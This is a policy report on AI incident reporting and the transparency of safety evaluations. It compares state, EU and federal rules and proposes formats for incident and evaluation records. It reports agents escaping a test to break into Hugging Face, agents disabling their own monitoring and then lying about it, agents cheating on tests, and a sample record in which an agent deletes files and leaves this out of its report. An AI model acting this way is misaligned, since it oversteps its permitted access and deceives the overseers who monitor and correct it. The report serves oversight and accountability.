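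California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts reports from members of the public as well as developers through its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Outsiders can't obtain any individual report, because all three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests.

They also exempt the summaries of the risks posed by internal use. These summaries could reveal more than the incident reports, because companies often run their most advanced models internally before release. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to carry out, as LawAI points out, so a company that looks less closely at the risks has less to report.

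There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its controls could help someone repeat the attack, particularly before other companies have fixed the same weakness. Developers might also write more candidly if competitors and lawyers can't read their reports. These arguments are strongest for technical details and recent events, and much weaker for a company's name and the number of incidents it reported two years ago.

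California's annual summaries won't name the developers or show how many AI agents they ran. If the state reports five incidents in 2027, two of them from internal use, readers won't be able to tell whether all five came from one developer. If the figure rises to ten in 2028, agents might have become more dangerous, companies might have run twice as many of them, or one company might have bought better monitoring software. Florida's hospital summaries, which named no hospital, had the same problem in the 1990s.

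In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while government checks what companies claim. Confidential reports can serve that purpose if the agency has enough expert staff to study them. State officials may also pass them to other parts of government. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could send its reports to other states over a secure system that financial regulators already use. Regulators would then have more information, but nobody outside government could check their conclusions.

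### Would the Hugging Face attack count?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Narayan, the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LawAI puts the number of agents at about 1,200, of which 700 took part in the attack. Some falsified the transcripts of their own actions.

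A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the state laws define in four ways. Three of the four definitions apply only after someone has been harmed.

| What makes an event reportable | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury | No, it caused no known injuries |
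| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. Such risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, the harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, for the same reason |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

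The fourth definition is the only one that might apply. The agents falsified records, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would have to judge that the behaviour showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe and establish that a model above the 10²⁶ threshold was responsible. Most of the agents were copies of an internal model, and LawAI could not confirm from public information how much computing power OpenAI used to train it.

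So one of the year's best-known AI safety incidents might not qualify. The states set a higher threshold for reporting than the FDA, which requires manufacturers of medical devices, including AI-enabled ones, to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. The fourth definition also gives developers the same kind of discretion that made California's disengagement reports inconsistent.

California may soon change its definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which mentions agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security. According to LawAI, the order directs officials to recommend a new definition that would cover loss of control like that at Hugging Face. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026)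 announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards. In December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom planned another order to let agencies put new AI rules into effect faster.

### The European rules

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it should cover many models that those laws don't. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

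Whether OpenAI had to report is less certain. A serious incident must directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products and later reused it for the models inside them. Harm to property seems the closest match for a hacking attack, but LawAI explains that "property" here appears to mean physical objects.

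The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same and gives companies five days to report such a breach. Neither is legally binding. LawAI argues that both should cover attacks by models as well as attacks on them. This makes sense because the guidelines mention models that copy themselves out of a secure system.

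The Act may also exempt models that a company hasn't put on the European market. OpenAI said it didn't intend to release the internal model behind most of the attack. But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks the released model probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting.

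Other incidents suggest that the uncertainty matters. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, according to LawAI, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Europeans can't check, because reports to the AI Office aren't published.

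### No general federal duty

Nothing comparable exists in federal law. The Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found in September that US law did not generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour before it caused concrete harm. Other rules apply in particular cases:

- Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
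- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its product is.

None of these rules clearly applies if a developer finds in its own tests that a model lies to its supervisors. The investor rule also might not cover a serious attack on someone else, because a break-in that badly hurts a small company may have little effect on the developer's finances.

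Congress has considered several ways to change this. LawAI describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have imposed transparency and incident reporting duties similar to the states'. It would have put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of those rules and given it $100 million a year. The draft drew heavy criticism because it would have overridden state laws. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, replaced it with the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the new bill, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

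The FRONTIER Act would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. A single federal file would be easier to study than separate state files, but only if the department published it. If it kept the reports confidential, outsiders would gain little, and states could lose the power to publish their own.

### What companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The state definitions might exclude even the Hugging Face attack, so the public probably learned of far more incidents from these accounts than it would have from an official summary.

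The figure of 19 doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because it doesn't account for how much the agents were used. It also leaves out anything the company missed or decided not to publish. The cases may be concentrated in May and June because the agents behaved worse in those months, or because OpenAI went back through its records after the Hugging Face attack and found older cases, as the device maker BD did after an FDA inspection.

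The Australian case shows how slowly information can reach the people affected. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The dates don't show whether OpenAI took three months to notice the breach, which better monitoring would fix, or knew about it earlier and didn't report it, which a reporting deadline would fix.

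On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial resembles the deception in the fourth state definition. But if OpenAI believes the behaviour may be harmless, it can reasonably decide that the risk of catastrophe hasn't materially increased and that it has nothing to report. An outsider would need the agents' full transcripts to challenge that judgement.

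On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had separately reported that Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Merken and Scarcella.

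In one case from Anthropic's account, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip apparently had no effect, since it was marked as spam. *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* in The Business Times reports that the police still objected to the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it, calling the delay "unacceptable". The police had the tip all along, but they had little reason to suspect that a message marked as spam came from an AI company's test, and only Anthropic had the records that could explain its origin.

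The state laws almost certainly would not have required a report about the tip, because nobody was hurt, Claude hadn't deceived Anthropic to escape its controls, and Haiku may well be below the computing threshold. Yet it is useful, especially for other agencies that accept tips online, to know that a model sent false information to murder investigators during a company's internal work.

These disclosures pass two of the three tests of useful scrutiny fairly easily. They told the public about behaviour it had not known about, and people acted on them. Anthropic suspended internet access, and California issued an executive order. The third test, confirmation by outsiders, is harder to pass. Hugging Face and the Australian government have their own systems to examine, so OpenAI can't be the only source on those attacks. Merken and Scarcella also report that outside researchers have found further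 incidents that they attribute to OpenAI's agents. But when an agent misbehaves entirely within a company's own network, the company usually has all the evidence. Attacks on other people's computers are therefore likely to be better documented than deception in internal tests, even though deception may be the earlier warning. California's collisions were similarly easier to check than its disengagements.

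The number of published cases is no better for ranking the two companies than miles per disengagement was for ranking self-driving cars. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concludes that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". That is right about comparisons and delays, but the voluntary reports also supplied much of the evidence used to argue that the law should require more.

### How complete the published test results are

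States now require transparency reports, but developers still don't measure the same things in the same way. The laws let each large developer choose its own risk thresholds and tests. If two companies both report that a new model stayed below the threshold for helping someone build a biological weapon, a reader can't tell which model is safer without knowing where each company set its threshold and how hard it tried to get dangerous help out of the model.

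Even a precise percentage can mislead. Suppose a model completes a dangerous hacking task in 5 percent of attempts. One developer gives it a single attempt at each task and reports a success rate of about 5 percent. Another gives the same model ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, its expected result is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Both developers have reported honestly, but the second developer's model looks eight times as dangerous as the first's, even though the models are identical. Readers can't compare the two using summaries that omit the number of attempts, and the state laws don't require developers to disclose that number.

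The best-known audit of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

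The 18-point fall probably exaggerates how much existing companies cut back. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI, that they had not scored before. The spread between companies is more informative, because it comes from one edition with one set of questions. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. But companies earn points for publishing information, so a high score doesn't show that the information is correct or that the model is safe.

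*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 evaluations from after release, many of them by outsiders. Developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers tested more thoroughly for bias and harmful content. But they could not fully replace the developers' reporting, because only the developers knew some facts, such as where their training data came from.

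Both audits came out before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has improved reporting. The law seems unlikely to help much with the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found, because the state laws require results on catastrophic risks but not on bias or environmental impact.

An outsider with access to internal data can find errors that readers of a published report cannot. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. METR had examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead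 of Anthropic's.

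## Designing public records of AI incidents and evaluations

Neither the American states nor the European Union plans to publish individual AI incidents, so nobody has settled what a public record of one should contain. Problems with older reporting schemes suggest most of the fields it needs. NHTSA's crash reports lack mileage, companies interpreted California's rule for reporting disengagements differently, and many medical device reports lack usable dates. AI developers could avoid these faults more easily than carmakers because their agents run on computers that can log every step.

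### Choosing the trigger

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

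State law is much narrower. California officials said even the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI.

The federal definition is broad enough, but the word "significant" leaves companies the same discretion as "system failure" does in California's driving rules. A better trigger would be something that software can observe:

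- an agent uses a login that nobody gave it
- it contacts a server outside its permitted list
- it edits or switches off a log or monitor
- the owner of an outside system complains

None of these requires the company to decide whether a catastrophe has become more likely. They would also cover many trivial events, so a developer could publish a count of blocked attempts and file a full record only when an agent got past a control or affected someone else. Deception is harder to cover, because an agent can lie in a progress report without touching any forbidden system. Companies would still have to judge what counts as deception, so they would probably report it less consistently.

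Under the federal guidance, an event isn't a control incident if an attacker directed the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. This distinction is useful for classifying causes, but it is a poor reason not to file a report, because a company may need weeks to find out whether there was an attacker. The company could report the event at once and add the cause later.

### Exposure and monitoring coverage

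Car crashes can be counted per mile driven, but AI work has no natural unit. Conversations are a reasonable measure for a chatbot. An agent's task, however, can last a minute or a day, and a developer can double the number of tasks by splitting each job in two. Counting incidents per agent-hour avoids that problem, but the rate then depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks and completes 10 tasks an hour causes one incident per 100 hours. On faster chips it might complete 20 tasks an hour, which would double its hourly incident rate even though its behavior hadn't changed.

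Developers could publish how many tasks their agents worked on and how many hours they ran, divided by setting (training, testing, internal work and customers' use) and by whether the agents had internet access. Access matters because an agent that can only edit text files has little chance to break into a website.

As with Level 2 crashes, exposure alone doesn't make companies comparable, because they can report only what they notice:

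reported incidents = true rate × tasks × share of tasks monitored × share of incidents the monitor catches

The two developers below are invented. Their agents are equally safe, and their monitors catch 80 percent of the incidents in the work they cover.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 10 million |
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 50 |
| Share of tasks monitored | 90% | 30% |
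| Incidents reported | 36 | 12 |
| Reports per million tasks | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Reports per million monitored tasks | 4 | 4 |

Developer A looks three times as dangerous as the other developer only because it monitors more of its agents' work. If both companies publish how many tasks they monitor, a reader can divide incidents by monitored tasks and get the same rate, 4, for each. The true rate is 5, because the monitors miss a fifth of the incidents. A developer can estimate that share by staging incidents and counting how many its monitor flags. If it flags 80 out of 100, the corrected rate is 4 / 0.8 = 5.

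The correction fails if the unmonitored work is riskier than the monitored work. Developer B might monitor office tasks but not training runs, where its agents take more unusual actions. Its rate of 4 would then describe only the office tasks. Developers therefore need to publish coverage for each setting, not only a company-wide average.

Outsiders have already estimated monitoring coverage at one company, OpenAI. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher there in July 2026. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they estimated that 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2 percent of traffic from its internal coding agents. But the monitor skipped about 10 percent of the eligible coding traffic from May to July, so it covered about 89 percent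 of the coding agents' traffic. When the review began, the monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning, the training runs in which a model learns by trial and error. The researchers also found ways for an agent to evade the monitor.

Even people who could read OpenAI's code could only narrow the first figure to a 19-point range, so published coverage figures need a margin of error too. Reports from victims offer a rough check on the monitor. If outside organisations report ten intrusions and the developer had already noticed eight, its monitor probably catches most intrusions of that kind, though this comparison reveals little about misbehaviour inside the company.

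### A sample incident record

This is what one record might look like. The company, model and event are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Example Labs, 2027-0148, version 2 |
| Trigger | Agent used a login that nobody had given it |
| Event | March 3, 2027 |
| Detection | March 19, by the automated monitor |
| First report | March 21 |
| Setting | Internal software maintenance |
| Model | Model K, version of February 20, unreleased |
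| Safeguards in force | Monitor on, internet blocked, no approval needed to delete files |
| Instructions | Repair a failing software test. No sign of an outside attacker |
| Narrative | The storage server was full and the agent had no access to it. It found another team's password in a log, signed in and deleted 40 files to make room. Its summary stated that it had repaired the test and did not mention the files |
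| Harm | Staff restored 31 files and lost nine. No outside system affected |
| Exposure | 1.2 million maintenance tasks in March, 85% monitored |
| Correction | April 2: version 1 gave 31 deleted files. The company then found nine with no backup |
| Withheld | Name of the storage system, for security |

The narrative answers fixed questions: what the agent was trying to do, what stood in its way, what it did next, and what it told people afterwards. A blank box would let companies write something as vague as "operator takeover", the phrase because of which researchers had to discard most of California's early disengagement reports. If every record answers the same questions, outsiders could search for cases where an agent used a password it had found, and count how often the agent left this out of its summary.

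A model's name is not enough to explain its behaviour. Companies often change a model without renaming it, and the same version can be harmless or destructive depending on its controls. In the example, a rule requiring a person to approve deletions would have saved the files whatever the model tried to do. If several companies' records showed that this rule was missing, other developers could add it before they lost anything.

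Recording separate dates for when an incident happened, when the company detected it and when the company reported it makes it possible to see where a delay came from. Hoefer notes that Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the police in July, and that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after it discovered the Medicare breach before it told the Australian government. Since the breach was in June and the government heard in September, OpenAI probably also took about two months to notice it. Better monitoring would shorten delays in detection, and a legal deadline would shorten delays in reporting.

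When a company corrects a record, the earlier versions should stay online. Companies could then file quickly, before they have all the facts, and readers could see which companies' first reports tend to leave out the worst facts, as Cruise's did.

### A sample evaluation record

Evaluations need their own records, because a single percentage does not show most of the choices behind it. Here is an invented record for the same model.

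| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Network intrusion test, version 3.1, 40 tasks |
| Model and safeguards | Model K, version of February 20, with refusals switched off |
| Prompts and tools | Full instructions attached. Command line, no internet, four-hour limit |
| Attempts | Five per task, 200 runs in total, none left out |
| Grading | A program checks the answer, then two people read every success |
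| Result | 80 runs passed the program, 24 of them by breaking the rules. Valid successes: 56 of 200, or 28% |
| Item-level results | One row per run, with task number, outcome, time taken and any rule broken |
| Transcripts | 20 runs chosen at random |
| Withheld | Text of 30 tasks, and the steps of working attacks |
| Changes since version 3.0 | Two broken tasks replaced |

A developer that relied on the program alone would report 40 percent instead of 28. This problem is realistic, since Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that all five models in a set of hacking tests cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Some searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the task.

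The institute's results also show why the number of runs matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 60 (12.6 percent), according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. A gap of seven runs could easily be luck, so the ranking of those two models means little. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 percent. If the runs were independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between that rate and GPT-5.4's.

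With item-level results, readers can calculate the chance of success in one attempt or in five, exclude broken tasks, and catch simple errors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR could see this because it had more than the summary, and any reader could have caught it if Anthropic had published the anonymous answers.

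The sample transcripts have to be chosen at random. A company that picks its own examples will choose runs that make its point clearly, so readers won't learn what an ordinary run looks like.

### What has to stay private

If a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the transcript should not be public, but the record can still include the result, the grading rules and the number of attempts. Records of attacks on safety systems should likewise leave out the method but can report the weakness. For example, OpenAI removed the details of a technique that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitor, but readers could still learn that the weakness existed.

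If test questions end up in a model's training data, later scores partly measure memory. The testing company Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But outsiders can't judge whether a hidden question is fair. Testers can partly address this by publishing a few examples, and the full test once they retire it.

Real conversations contain users' names, health problems and business secrets. Removing names may not be enough if the remaining details identify someone, so incident records should describe what a user asked for without quoting it.

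Openness about methods can't fix another weakness, which is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Imagine a model that breaks rules in 10 percent of tasks it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it takes to be tests. Version A suspects a test in 20 percent of evaluation runs, and version B, which is better at spotting artificial settings, in 90 percent:

Version A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

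Version B: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

Version B looks four times as safe, but both versions would break rules equally often in work they treated as real. Developers could publish how often a model's output mentions that a task may be a test, and report results for those runs separately. That would help only partly, because a model can treat a task as a test without mentioning it. Incident rates from real use are therefore a necessary check on test results, and a model that scores well but has many incidents per monitored task deserves a closer look.

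### Testing every model on the same tasks

Most public data on AI safety come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs models from different companies through the same 17 sets of tests, so developers can't choose an easy test or an unusual way to count successes.

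*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tests, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

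The gap between the first two and Gemini is far too big to be luck. The gap between 0.8 and 4.1 is less certain. With only 125 runs per model, it would come to about one cheating run against five, which is weak evidence of a difference. (The actual number of runs must be higher, because 4.1 percent isn't a possible average for 25 scenarios with five runs each.)

Giving every model the same test is the best way to compare them, but it doesn't replace incident records. The test scenarios may not resemble the work people give their agents, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave unusually well. Outside testers can usually examine only released models, while some of the most serious incidents in 2026 involved internal models.

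### The case for confidentiality

Hoefer points out that a good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to establish. A company that expects its reports to be used against it in court may write as little as possible, or avoid looking for incidents at all.

Aviation has the best-known answer. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were unwilling to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.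 NASA, which can't punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions before they remove identifying details. The FAA can't use the report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it may still record a violation. It waives the penalty, however, if the mistake was unintentional, the person filed the report within ten days and the FAA had found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.

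ASRS has received more than 2 million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under such terms. The evidence that the reports prevented crashes is weaker, because radar, training and cockpit warning systems improved over the same decades, and there is no comparable country without such a scheme to use as a control. NASA also warns that the number of reports about a problem is only a minimum estimate of how often it happens.

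Anyone can search the public ASRS database and read individual narratives that describe mistakes without identifying who made them. California's plan for anonymous annual totals would hide what the mistakes were as well as who made them. But removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier AI companies, so a detailed narrative could easily reveal which company was involved.

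Pilots can also conceal more than companies can. If a pilot doesn't report a near miss, the information may be lost, whereas a law can make a developer keep its logs. Airlines must still report accidents to investigators, regardless of what their pilots tell NASA. So the aviation example supports confidentiality for near misses much more than for incidents that harm other people.

GovAI's proposals follow a similar division but rely more on compulsion. It wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and it wants independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it, and plan repairs, which regulators would follow up on. Governments would also test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses,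 to encourage early and candid reports.

NHTSA rejected near-miss reports for robotaxis as too much work. That objection is weaker here, since software could fill in most of an AI near-miss record from the logs. The safe harbour is the riskiest part, because if it covers too much, a company could escape liability for real damage by reporting it promptly. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them use the logs and other evidence. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, pairs such protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which seems necessary. GovAI is right to suggest a trial first, because ASRS shows only how individuals, not companies, respond to protection.

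Victims' accounts can also encourage candour. In November 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI both published reports on an incident in which Trajectory's agents had probed Epoch's website. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues that each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. That pressure doesn't exist when an agent misbehaves inside its developer's own network.

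### What vetted evaluators could see and publish

Instead of publishing all their safety evidence, companies increasingly let a few trusted outsiders see it in confidence, and the public reads the outsiders' conclusions. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It gives evaluators access instead, and requires them to hold no shares in the company they examine.

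METR did several such reviews in 2026, on different terms. A pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the test of OpenAI's monitor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an older agreement for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

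| Review | What METR could use | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Internal models and other confidential information | Remove its own confidential information, or quietly leave the pilot before approving any for release |
| OpenAI's monitor | Code, the monitor's prompts and interviews with about a dozen staff | Remove details. It cut those of a technique for hiding agents' actions |
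| Anthropic on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Remove anything or block publication. It removed nothing |
| Anthropic on the pace of research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Remove any confidential information. It cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the third review but changed it the least, so a review's formal terms don't predict how much readers will see. The review's subject matters more, because evidence about the pace of research can help competitors.

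Access to unpublished material did produce knowledge. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, a judgment that few readers of the published document alone could have made with much authority.

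METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relationships with companies limits what it reports. In the four-company pilot, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for future access.

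Deep access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR shares details of unreleased models only with the researchers who work on them, and has them use codenames such as "playful-panda". Even so, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a reason to keep the number of vetted groups small, but having fewer groups makes it more important that other people can check their work.

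Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says companies could then copy each other's safety methods, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and the public could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She concedes that disclosure will never be complete, and that her own team didn't publish its prompts or code. Her case is strong because nobody yet agrees on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can give a short verdict because accounting has settled rules, but a verdict on this risk depends on choices that other experts might reject.

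If an evaluator must withhold evidence, it can at least list what it is leaving out. METR did this in the November assessment with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew how much of the conclusion they were taking on trust.

### Who should see what

These arguments suggest giving a regulator the full report, the public a redacted record of each incident, and approved researchers access to logs and transcripts. Vaccine safety research already uses a similar split between public VAERS reports and restricted medical records.

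The public layer is the easiest to strip of useful information. Independent Australia favours standardised public summaries alongside fuller confidential reports, but warns that a register that reveals nothing meaningful would be a public-relations exercise. The redacted version should therefore stay close to the sample record above, with every field either filled in or marked as withheld for a stated reason. Near misses could appear without the company's name, as in ASRS. Records of incidents that harmed outsiders should name the company, because the victims usually know its identity already and other potential victims need to know it too.

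Someone other than the company has to decide what is redacted, and whether text is public or hidden by default matters just as much. Under the federal crash order, text that a company calls confidential stays hidden by default, as Tesla's narratives did for months. An AI law could reverse this by making narratives public after, say, 90 days unless the regulator has agreed to withhold part of them. The regulator would need enough staff to meet the deadline, and would have to delay publishing any weakness that other companies hadn't yet fixed.

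Full reports to a regulator are of little use if nobody reads them, and the FDA already lacks the staff to review most device malfunctions. AI agencies would face the same shortage once they received large numbers of near-miss reports. Ziosi notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incoming reports.

Approved researchers need protection from both the company and the regulator, since either could exclude its critics if it chose who got access. Britain's application process for drug safety data already carries this risk. An independent panel could approve applicants based on their question, methods and security, but have no say over their findings. Such access would also suit research that the public file can't support, and might help journals avoid a flood of AI papers like the one based on FAERS data.

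None of this covers AI that runs outside its developer's reach. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where the developer has no logs and can't count tasks. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. For these systems, the reports will have to come from victims and the businesses that run the agents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining different kinds of reporting, and its options include reports from the public and journalists. Like VAERS reports, these could reveal a new kind of attack but not how common it is.
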